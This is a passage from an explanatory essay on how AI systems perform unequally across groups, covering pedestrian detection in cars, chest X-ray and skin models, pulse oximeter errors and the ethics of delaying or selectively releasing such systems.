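The strips follow a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and Mazda systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a body. They consider this a concern for road workers and emergency crews, who wear similar strips, although real safety vests also have fluorescent fabric, which might change the results. In night-time tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility clothing improved some cars' ability to avoid a pedestrian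 and caused others to fail to detect one at all, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Cars in those tests avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, so results for older cars may soon be out of date.

None of these cars were driverless. The Subaru hit the mannequin in one of 53 trials, while the Honda and Mazda hit it in more than 80% of theirs, so a manufacturer can avoid this kind of failure even in an ordinary car.

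### From a missed detection to a collision

A detector that misses 44% of children in single images won't cause a car to hit 44% of the children it meets. A car gets many chances to notice each person, and it needs to do so only in time to stop. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* is how hard it brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 7 metres per second squared. It covers 5.6 metres during the delay and 8.8 metres while braking, so it needs about 14.4 metres.

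If a child is in view 40 metres ahead, the car has about 2.3 seconds in which to detect the child and still be able to stop. A camera taking ten images a second would capture 23 in that time. Misses in successive images tend to go together, for instance when a parked van half hides the child for much of the approach. If misses were independent, a 44% chance of a miss in each image would mean a chance of less than one in 100 million of missing the child in all 23. The real risk is much higher, but we can't work out how much higher from image tests.

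The car also has to track objects by linking detections over time. Tracking software might wait for three detections before treating an object as real, to avoid braking for reflections. Once it has confirmed a pedestrian, it can predict their position for a few images even if the detector loses them. If misses were independent of each other, three detections would take an average of 3.9 images for adults and 5.4 for children. At ten images a second and 40 km/h, the car would travel about 1.6 metres further before confirming a child than an adult.

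That distance rarely matters when the child is 40 metres away, but it matters a great deal if the child steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead. In the example, a car that reacts to the first image stops with about half a metre to spare, while one that reacts two images later hits the child at about 17 km/h. At 25 km/h, the same car needs only 7 metres to stop, so it could react ten images later and still avoid the collision. A gap in detection between groups is therefore most dangerous at higher speeds and where people appear suddenly.

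Besides cameras, driverless cars may carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, and radar, which uses radio waves and can measure an object's speed directly. If a camera missed 40% of a group and lidar missed 10%, and the failures were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. The failures are often related, though, because a van that hides a child from the camera may also hide the child from the lidar. New sensors can also have their own weaknesses. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research in which detectors using thermal images worked poorly in new settings because of unbalanced training data. The car also has to act on what its sensors detect. Two of the three SUVs in the clothing tests had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that performed badly had radar.

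After detecting a pedestrian, the car still has to decide whether to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* tests this decision separately, by checking whether general-purpose AI models yield to some pedestrians more readily than others. Human drivers, the baseline for comparison, are also known to show racial and gender bias in yielding. A car can also break a rule meant to protect people it hasn't yet detected, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses.

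A group's injury rate depends on how often its members encounter these cars, how often those encounters become dangerous, how often the car responds too late, and how badly an impact hurts them. Image tests measure only part of what makes a car respond too late, and the ones described here used publicly available research models rather than the software in a working driverless taxi. The tests could exaggerate the danger, since a car has more images and often more sensors. They could also understate it, since Li and colleagues left out people who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, who are the hardest to detect.

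Weak detection sometimes shows up in crash figures. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but did not reduce them on unlit roads at night.

### What crash records show

The largest comparison of driverless and human-driven crashes comes from Waymo itself. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its rate was 93% lower. Because 7 is a small number, the underlying count is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 3 to 14. Even 14 would be an 85% reduction if the estimate for human drivers is right.

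That estimate comes from police crash records. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and increases it because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The 32% is a national figure and may not fit every city, but without that increase the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall only to about 63, still nine times the number Waymo had.

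Independent researchers have also found large reductions in crashes overall. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of human drivers' crashes. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The study counted only 64 driverless crashes of any kind, too few to show much about particular groups of pedestrians. It also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major driverless taxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

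Waymo divides its published results by city and type of crash, with pedestrians as a single category. Neither these results nor the headline results from IIHS are broken down by the pedestrian's age or skin tone. Companies may know more from their own tests, as Cruise did about its cars' difficulties with children.

Even a full breakdown of Waymo's crashes by type of pedestrian would settle little at present. Suppose 10% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or about 9, would have involved children. If Waymo's cars had injured no children, the data would still be consistent with a true reduction for children of only 60%, compared with 93% for pedestrians in general.

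The total does put a rough limit on the risk to a fairly large group. If all seven crashes had involved children, that would still be fewer than the nine expected with human drivers, so children are probably safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers if the 10% assumption is about right. The same reasoning fails for a much smaller group. If wheelchair users were involved in 1% of human drivers' crashes, human drivers would be expected to injure about one of them over the 271 million miles. Waymo's cars could be twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are without changing the total much.

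## How medical models fail for some patients

Two medical models can show the same gap between groups for different reasons, and the reason affects what a developer can do about it. More training images won't help a model that predicts the wrong thing, and a better model won't help if the device that supplies its data misreads some patients.

### Predicting the wrong thing

The best-known case is an American algorithm used in selecting patients with complex illnesses for extra help. It predicted patients' health costs as a measure of their medical need, a problem that Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost also depends on insurance, referrals and how clinicians respond to a patient.

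Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and receives care costing $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives care costing $7,000. A model that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the first patient as needier, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. A program that accepts everyone above $10,000 will help only the first patient.

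An ordinary validation study would compare the predictions with actual costs and find nothing wrong. To notice the failure, a team has to check whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. They later developed a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

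The study shows that the software changed who qualified for care, but it does not show how many people became sicker as a result. It also covers only one algorithm at one academic medical center.

### Labels, prevalence and a shared threshold

Much of the research on X-ray models uses large public collections whose disease labels come from software that processes radiologists' reports. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three of these collections, separately and together, using 707,626 images in all. They studied the "no finding" label, which a model gives to an X-ray when it detects no disease. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to see first, a sick patient who wrongly gets this label goes to the back of the queue.

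With one threshold for everyone, the model for a Boston hospital labeled ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It labeled healthy patients in these groups as ill less often. The model was therefore biased towards labeling these patients healthy, rather than more prone to both errors.

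Faulty labels could be one cause. If radiologists miss disease more often in some groups, or the labeling software misreads their reports more often, the model learns those errors. Testing may not reveal them, because the test labels have the same faults. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure it.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined another explanation, that the patient groups differ. They tested a similar model on the Boston data at a fixed threshold, then resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows how often the model labeled an abnormal X-ray as clear and how often it missed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

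| Patients | Abnormal X-ray labeled clear | Same, after matching | Effusion missed | Same, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Asian | 17% | 19% | 16% | 18% |
| Black | 25% | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Women | 21% | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Men | 19% | 19% | 16% | 18% |

Matching reduced the gap between Black and white patients from 6 percentage points to 1 for the "no finding" label. One likely reason is that the groups had different illnesses. Effusions appeared in 27% of white patients' X-rays and 17% of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among the patients their models missed, which suggests they are relatively easy to detect. If so, Black patients' illnesses were harder to spot on average.

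That helps to explain the gap, but hospitals don't treat matched samples of patients. In the original, unmatched data, the model labeled a quarter of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as clear. Matching also left the gap in missed effusions almost unchanged, at 5 points.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) checked in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* whether such gaps were limited to a few older models. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine image-analysis networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each model had a single threshold, set to find 80% of the cases in a validation set. At the two American hospitals that recorded race, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones.

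At the shared threshold, however, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically found 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients, and wrongly flagged 13% of healthy Hispanic patients and 28% of healthy white patients. The difference in cases found is less certain than the difference in false alarms, because no model at either hospital had a significant racial gap in the share of cases it found.

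Networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group showed about the same gap as networks trained on the hospital's usual mix, so a shortage of images from minority patients is probably not the main cause here. For age, however, 64 of the 117 models were significantly worse at the ranking itself, so they were less able to tell sick from healthy patients in some age groups.

The study may have missed smaller racial differences in how well models rank patients. It measured ranking by the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. In Boston, that chance typically differed by 6 percentage points between the racial groups for which the models did best and worst, but only a gap above about 8 points would have been statistically significant.

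A model can also fail women by raising more false alarms rather than by missing more disease. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia model tested on 250 women and 250 men with pneumonia, and on the same number of each without it. The model detected pneumonia in 200 women and 205 men who had it, but wrongly flagged 73 women and 55 men who did not.

Some reported gaps partly reflect the choice of measure. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps of 8.7 points by race and 1.6 points by sex for an X-ray model. It measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to be lower when a disease is rarer. Disease rates in its data varied substantially by race but little by sex.

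All these X-ray studies ran models on stored images. They show disparities between groups, and missed disease is a plausible danger, but they don't show that any patient was harmed.

### Vision-language models and chatbots

Newer X-ray models learn from images paired with written reports, so they don't need a separate disease label for each image. They can still perform worse for some groups, even if this training makes them less prone to copying biased labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one such model, CheXzero, wrongly labeled X-rays as clear more often for women, Black patients and adults under 40. The rate for women aged 18 to 40 was about 20 percentage points higher than for women over 80.

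Unusually, the study also compared the model with three radiologists. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero had larger gaps between groups than they did. But if the test set had the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 of the images came from Black patients. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images can't support. The test probably treated 1,000 resampled versions of the same data as separate evidence.

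CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists overall on the three conditions that the paper presents in most detail, so a group could be further behind other groups with CheXzero than with radiologists and still get more correct diagnoses.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions about X-rays, with equal numbers of images for each sex, age band and finding. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu detected 67% of them. The first two models also wrote fluent explanations of why the lung looked normal, so a doctor reading the answer would have had no warning of the error.

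Both models again found none of the collapsed lungs in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each one. A version of Qwen ten times larger found only 4% of the cases in the first collection. The models' internal activity contained at least some of the information needed, since a simple classifier could use it to detect collapsed lungs.

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL scored 53% and 52% overall, where guessing would score 50%, so their overall accuracy was some sign that they were unreliable. Overall accuracy was more misleading for MedGemma, which scored highest of the five models at 70% but missed 62% of collapsed lungs. A hospital can't solve this problem by excluding the affected patients, because it doesn't yet know who has a collapsed lung. The tests didn't cover the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

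These models can also respond to a description of the patient instead of the image. Sometimes the image never reaches the model, for example because a hospital's software fails to retrieve it. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that vision-language models may then invent a diagnosis that varies with the patient's stated demographics. A developer who tests only with images present won't discover this.

Users sometimes tell general chatbots their age, sex or race. Lee and colleagues cite evaluations in which a general-purpose language model's clinical answers varied by race and gender. They call this a model disparity because the research has generally not shown that patients were harmed. They also caution that results for one prompt or model version may not hold for another, so tests of last year's chatbot are weak evidence about the current one.

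### Too few examples

Skin images are the standard example of scarce data. Paxton and colleagues cite a series of studies in which models classified skin lesions less accurately on darker skin, which is rare in most training collections. Lee and colleagues report that in one test, on a diverse set of images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Neither finding shows what happened to patients.

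In a 2026 study, Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight skin cancer models and found no significant difference by skin type in ranking, sensitivity or false positives. The test set had 2,394 images of the lightest skin types, 1,917 of intermediate types and 689 of the darkest. Given how they divided the data, the models had probably trained on about 1,400 images of the darkest types, so the result may not hold for models trained on far fewer.

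The study could also have missed a moderate gap. A difference in the ranking measure typically had to exceed 7 percentage points to be statistically significant, and only some of the 689 images showed cancer.

Training data often includes no children. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, say that models trained only on adults transfer poorly to children, whose diseases look different on X-rays. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes a 2024 study of adult software that detects four chest conditions. Across all the children, it ranked sick patients above healthy ones at least 97% of the time for every condition. Yet at the usual adult threshold, it detected only half of the collapsed lungs in the youngest children, up to about two years old.

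Choosing a new threshold for children raised that figure to 60%. Software can therefore perform well across all children and still fail dangerously in babies, so a hospital that restricts software by age needs to know at which ages performance drops.

### Faulty measurements

A model can also fail because its data were measured wrongly. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates the oxygen in the blood from light that passes through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make readings on dark skin too high compared with the reference standard, a test of blood drawn from an artery.

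*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* compared the two methods using five large American hospital databases. It counted cases of hidden hypoxemia, in which the oximeter read 88% or higher but the first arterial blood test of the patient's stay showed less than 88%. These cases occurred in every racial group but were more common in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than in white patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a separate study of 26,603 intensive care patients, in which the rates were 3.6% for white patients and 6.2% for Black patients.

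The five-database study also found that patients with hidden hypoxemia were more likely to die in hospital and had worse organ function afterwards, after adjustment for age, sex and existing organ failure. This is closer to evidence of patient harm than anything in the X-ray or skin research. But patients with hidden hypoxemia may have been sicker in ways the adjustment didn't capture. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about whether the harm differs by race.

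Oximeter errors vary too much among Black patients to be fixed by subtracting the same amount from every reading. The review of skin pigmentation includes a study of 151,070 patients in which oximeters read 0.6 percentage points too high on average for Black patients and 0.2 points too low for white patients. The standard deviation of the errors differed much more, at 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for white patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that even when an oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, its next normal reading was less reliable for a Black patient than for a white one.

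Suppose a model warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, and an oxygen level below 90% counts heavily towards a warning. A patient's true level is 86%, but the oximeter reads 92%, so the model gives no warning. If the developer also used oximeter readings to decide which patients had deteriorated, the test data would record this patient as stable and the missing warning as correct. The developer would need arterial blood tests to find the error.

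There is little direct evidence of how much oximeter errors affect working models. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, says that these errors can carry into models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood from oximeter readings. The best model's typical error was about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients. This error measure counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show whether the model made Black patients look healthier than they were.

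### Moving to another hospital

A gap in error rates between groups at one hospital may be smaller, larger or reversed at another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models wrongly labeled women as healthy more often than men in data from Boston and Stanford, but did the opposite in data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH hospital admits patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, so its patients differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

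Fairness results from one place can mislead a buyer in another. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional X-ray model that was about equally accurate overall. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on Boston images that neither model had seen before, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on four collections from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. A hospital in Spain that chose CheXzero based on the Boston results could therefore have bought the less fair model for its own patients.

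Correcting a model's bias at one hospital doesn't guarantee that it will be fair at another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study of X-rays, skin images and eye scans, in which models adjusted to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. Researchers often don't check whether a correction works elsewhere. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, reviewed 16 studies of ways to reduce bias and found clear tests on outside hospitals or datasets in only four. Only one of those four concerned a characteristic of patients, skin color. The others dealt with differences between hospitals, tissue stains or surgeons. The review left out some technical studies that used the Boston data, so the literature may contain more such tests.

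When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their chest X-rays from several hospitals, 40 of the 117 models appeared to rank patients significantly less well in some racial groups, although none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. A team that pools data to get enough patients from a small group should therefore also report each hospital's results separately.

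Using a model at a new hospital can expose a failure that its developers never measured. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten models on images from an independent British hospital trust. The models tended to miss more COVID-19 cases in women than in men, and five were significantly worse at ranking women by likelihood of COVID-19 than at ranking men. The tests used stored images, so they do not show whether the hospitals sent sick women home.

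### What cleared devices report

A hospital usually can't find these gaps by reading the public documents for a device it wants to buy. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the summaries for 168 devices authorized in 2024. Of these summaries, 73 (43.5%) reported the sex of participants in the supporting studies, and 26 (15.5%) reported their race or ethnicity. Even a summary that lists participants by race may not show whether the device worked equally well for each group. Only 30 of the devices were intended for use in children.

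Reporting has improved from a very low level. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes an earlier count of 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023, in which only 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity.

Reports of performance by group appear to be rarer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 review covering devices from before and after 2020, found no reported bias assessment for 91.3% of them. The remaining assessments mostly covered sex and age, and often left out race and skin tone. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a January 2026 review of 20 approved products, found none that reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three reported differences in performance between makes of scanner. One of the three detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's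 scanners and 69% on another's.

The FDA may receive more information than it publishes, so a missing result doesn't prove that nobody did the test.

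## Choosing to delay, release to everyone, or release to some

In the two-group example, clinicians find 80% of the cases in the large group A and 70% in the small group B. A new model would find 90% in A but only 60% in B. The hospital can wait for a better model, use this one on everyone, or use it only on A. People who accept these figures may still disagree about which to choose. Some would hold the model back until it works equally well for every group, some would choose the option that finds the most cases in total, and some would reject any option that leaves a group worse off than before.

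### Waiting until performance is equal

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, describe the case for what they call equitable deployment, which means holding a system back until it works equally well for every group. They do not endorse delay in every case. They were replying to Goetz and colleagues' discussion of selective deployment.

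They argue that health systems always distribute resources unequally, so the basis for doing so needs scrutiny. A supporter of delay could add that a hospital offering better diagnosis to the groups with the most data is rewarding them for their better access to medicine in the past. Gallifant and colleagues accept that a first calculation may favour releasing the model to the group it serves well, but they think the indirect effects are harder to work out.

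Gallifant and colleagues also doubt that the benefits are as large as developers believe. They are especially worried when a model already fails for one group in testing, because developers test it in the most favourable conditions it will ever have. Such a model may be relying on superficial patterns in the training data that will stop working in a real clinic, even for A. If the model found only 78% of A's cases in practice, using it on A alone would miss 18 people whom clinicians would have found, and B would gain nothing.

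The proposed remedy is silent evaluation, which means running the model on current patients without showing staff its output. This is a good reason to test a model in A before using it there, but not to keep waiting for B once the test has confirmed A's gain.

Requiring equal performance also makes little sense when existing care is unequal. Suppose a better model found 85% of cases in A and 80% in B. Both groups would do better than they do with clinicians, and the gap between them would halve, but a developer who required equal performance would withhold the model. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, which sets out a framework for hospitals, treats an algorithm's fairness and its effect on health equity as separate questions. Care can become more equal with an algorithm that performs unequally, or less equal with one that raises no fairness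 concerns on past data.

### Counting the total, or protecting each group

A utilitarian would release the model to everyone rather than delay, because it finds 90 more cases in A and only 10 fewer in B. On this view, each missed illness matters equally, even when the patient belongs to a large and well-studied group like A, so a hospital that waits fails 80 people on balance.

Health services sometimes use a test on everyone despite knowing that it works less well for some groups. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) describes the stool test that Britain uses to screen for bowel cancer, which finds fewer cancers in women than in men at any given threshold. Britain uses the same threshold for both sexes, although Sweden and Finland have lowered it for women. But women are presumably better off with this test than with no screening,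 so the example doesn't show that a hospital may harm a small group to help a large one.

The utilitarian argument supports general release only when the alternative is delay. A utilitarian who can separate the groups will use the model on A and clinicians on B, because this finds 880 cases instead of 870.

Someone who thinks no group should fall below its baseline will make the same choice for a different reason. Vandersluis and Savulescu reject a general release in which B loses diagnoses, because it treats harm to one group as "collateral damage" in pursuing benefits for another, which they say conflicts with widely accepted norms in medical ethics. Protecting each group's baseline still allows gaps between groups to grow, as in the version of the example where the model finds 75% of B's cases.

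### Levelling down and the priority view

Delay does not change B's situation. It keeps the two groups closer together only by denying A a benefit, which is a form of levelling down. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) discusses why levelling down troubles people who think inequality is bad in itself. Their view seems to imply that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody who is blind. He thought this objection had great force but was not decisive.

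*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the objection to AI. It argues that researchers adopted strict equality as their default, intentionally or not, and that enforcing it has caused avoidable harm to everyone involved. In one of its examples, some passengers must be thrown overboard for any to survive, and strict equality would mean letting everyone die.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends the value of equality. He thinks the levelling down objection gets most of its force from the assumption that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He rejects this assumption, partly because it conflicts with the idea that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve. If he is right, an unfair outcome can be bad in one way even when it harms no one. But Temkin treats equality as one value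 among several, and he doesn't think it would be better to blind everybody for the sake of equality.

One of Parfit's examples fits the release decision closely. He uses numbers to represent how well off people are and compares three outcomes:

- Everyone is at 100, as under delay.
- Half are at 100 and half at 200, as when a developer releases a system only to the group it helps.
- Half are at 70 and half at 200, as when a developer releases it to everyone and it harms one group.

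Parfit's "moderate" egalitarians prefer selective release to delay, because the benefit to half the people outweighs the inequality. They may still think harmful general release is worse than delay, despite its higher total. Only "strong" egalitarians might prefer delay to selective release. Parfit (2012) later argued that moderates don't escape the levelling down objection, since they must still say something is good about levelling down. That dispute doesn't affect the release decision, because a moderate would release the system anyway.

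Parfit offered the priority view as an alternative to valuing equality. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but how they compare with others doesn't matter in itself. He compared being badly off to being at high altitude, where breathing would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Someone who holds this view sees nothing good in levelling down, and accepts that a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a smaller benefit to worse-off people.

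The choice between harmful general release and delay therefore depends on how much priority the worse off should get. In Parfit's example, harmful general release is worse than delay only if each unit lost by the people who fall to 70 counts more than 3.3 times as much as each unit gained by the people who rise to 200. In the two-group example, a diagnosis in B would have to count more than nine times as much as one in A. Selective release is better than delay whatever the weight, because B loses nothing. The priority view is thus a strong reason to prefer selective release to delay, but it doesn't rule out harming B when the hospital can't separate the groups. Ruling that out requires a principle against harming one group to benefit another.

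The best philosophical support for delay may come from what Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing. Fairness may require that if some people get a good, everyone should. For example, a health service funded by all taxpayers might owe them all the same access to a new diagnostic tool. But on this view, an inequality that nobody can prevent is not unjust, so we need to know why the model works badly for B and whether its developer could have done better.

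### The breast cancer and melanoma cases

Vandersluis and Savulescu use two cases to develop their position. The first is the breast cancer tool mentioned earlier, which researchers at the University of Cambridge built using data from almost a million women. It predicts how a patient would fare with different treatments, and doctors and patients use it widely. The researchers left men out. About one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women who do, and hormonal differences make it hard to apply results from women to men.

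They think the researchers were right to release the tool for women only. Breast cancer kills almost 45,000 people a year in the United States, so the tool could help many women soon. Men's care would stay the same. A version that included the few available male patients might have recommended the wrong treatments to men and made the predictions worse for women. Waiting for enough male data would have withheld a large benefit from women without helping men.

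The second case is melanoma on dark skin, which resembles breast cancer in men in several ways. Melanoma is about 30 times as common in light-skinned people as in dark-skinned people. Dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and have worse outcomes, and the disease can look different on dark skin. Google reported in 2020 that its model diagnosed skin conditions at least as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. Google released its DermAssist app, which used the model, to people of all skin tones, despite the shortage of dark-skinned training samples described earlier.

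The app has never been tested in a prospective clinical trial, so Vandersluis and Savulescu judge a hypothetical version of it. Google may have accepted many false alarms on dark skin to avoid missing cancers. If those false alarms led more dark-skinned people to see specialists and get effective treatment, the app could benefit them overall despite the unnecessary worry and expense. In that case, Google should release it to everyone, with accurate figures for each group. If the app did dark-skinned users more harm than good, there would be a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently gathered more data.

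The Cambridge researchers had a small budget, while Google was worth about $1.5 trillion. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that Google could reasonably be expected to pay for representative samples, but they set this aside by assuming that money alone could not produce the data quickly. Without that assumption, Google's failure to collect the data looks much more like an injustice it could have prevented.

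### The decision procedure and its conditions

Vandersluis and Savulescu's reasoning amounts to a procedure in which the developer answers these questions in order:

1. Would the poorly served group be better off overall with the system than with its present care? If so, release the system to everyone and tell people how accurate it is for each group.
2. If not, is there a reliable way to keep the group from using the system or being affected by it? If there isn't, delay the release.
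3. If there is, would the system give the other groups a large benefit that they couldn't reasonably get in another way? If it wouldn't, there is little reason to exclude anyone.
4. Is there a good scientific reason for the missing data, and can the excluded group get good care from people in the meantime? If so, release the system selectively. If not, the case for selective release is much weaker, especially if the group has suffered discrimination.

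A developer often can't answer the first question. For example, Google's published data included too few samples of the darkest skin type to show whether the app would help or harm people with that skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu's definition of selective deployment covers groups for whom a model is expected to perform poorly or "unpredictably", so they would exclude such a group to protect it.

They attach further conditions to selective release, beyond the openness, easier access to human diagnosis and urgent data collection already mentioned. The developer must tell excluded patients when they can expect to be included. Clinicians should have better training in how the disease appears in those patients. Regulators should check both the scientific reason for the exclusion and the plan to end it, and governments may need to pay for data that companies can't profitably collect.

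Vandersluis and Savulescu call selective deployment a short-term solution, which is hard to reconcile with their view that it is easier to justify when nobody can collect the missing data in the short or medium term. For a very rare condition, a developer can't promise that the exclusion will be brief. It might be more honest for the developer to commit to a date for reviewing the data instead of a date for including the group.

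### Does selective release compound past injustice?

Dark-skinned people, unlike men, have suffered historic injustice as a group. Past discrimination may also have contributed to the shortage of data, since it has reduced dark-skinned people's access to care and their willingness to take part in research. Giving light-skinned patients a new benefit first could therefore add to that injustice.

Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that anyone who objects to one group benefiting first must also object to the breast cancer tool. A critic could answer that men are not a disadvantaged group, but Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that men of African descent are more likely than white men to get breast cancer. The critic would then have to deny the tool to women, including disadvantaged women, until it worked for those men. The critic could reply that we should compare whole groups, so that women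 may go before men but light-skinned people may not go before dark-skinned people. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that the more disadvantaged group should have priority. But they follow Parfit in saying that this priority has limits, and they think a large benefit to light-skinned patients can outweigh it.

Their use of the priority view is looser than Parfit's. He was concerned with how badly off each person is, while they rank groups by general disadvantage. The two approaches can give opposite answers. Men with breast cancer are 35% more likely to die of it than women with it, so judging by the disease alone would give men priority. The conclusion about the breast cancer tool holds either way, because releasing it to women takes nothing from men.

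They also deny that excluding dark-skinned people from a melanoma app is like turning them away from an emergency room. A hospital can admit people by changing its policy, but it can't create a reliable model by deciding that everyone should have one. They concede that the distinction isn't always clear, since nobody may have tried hard enough to collect the missing data.

Goetz and colleagues make a related distinction between exclusions based on biology and those based on social categories, which are more likely to repeat past injustice. Melanoma on dark skin involves both biological and social factors, because pigment affects how the disease looks and unequal access to care affects how many images researchers have.

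The argument is weaker for common diseases. Vandersluis and Savulescu say that diabetes, which disproportionately affects darker-skinned people, raises different ethical questions because developers have plenty of opportunity to collect data. The same is true of the gaps in chest X-ray models described earlier, because lung disease is common in every racial group. A developer who left Black patients out of an X-ray model could not justify it by saying the disease is rare.

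### Does it reward building for the majority?

If a company can sell a product that works only for the majority, it may put less effort into making it work for everyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider this a major practical problem and rely on regulators to solve it. They also point out that companies can already sell products to everyone without revealing that the products work badly for some groups. Under selective release, a company at least loses the excluded group's business, though for a melanoma tool that group accounts for only about 3% of cases.

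Delay would help the excluded group only if it made the developer collect that group's data sooner. Suppose the hospital tests the whole population in the two-group example every year. Group A gets 90 fewer diagnoses for each year of delay. A better model that found 75% of B's cases would give B five more diagnoses a year than clinicians do. If every diagnosis counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it brings B's better model forward by more than 18 years. If a diagnosis in B counts five times as much as one in A, the delay must bring the model forward by more than 3.6 years.

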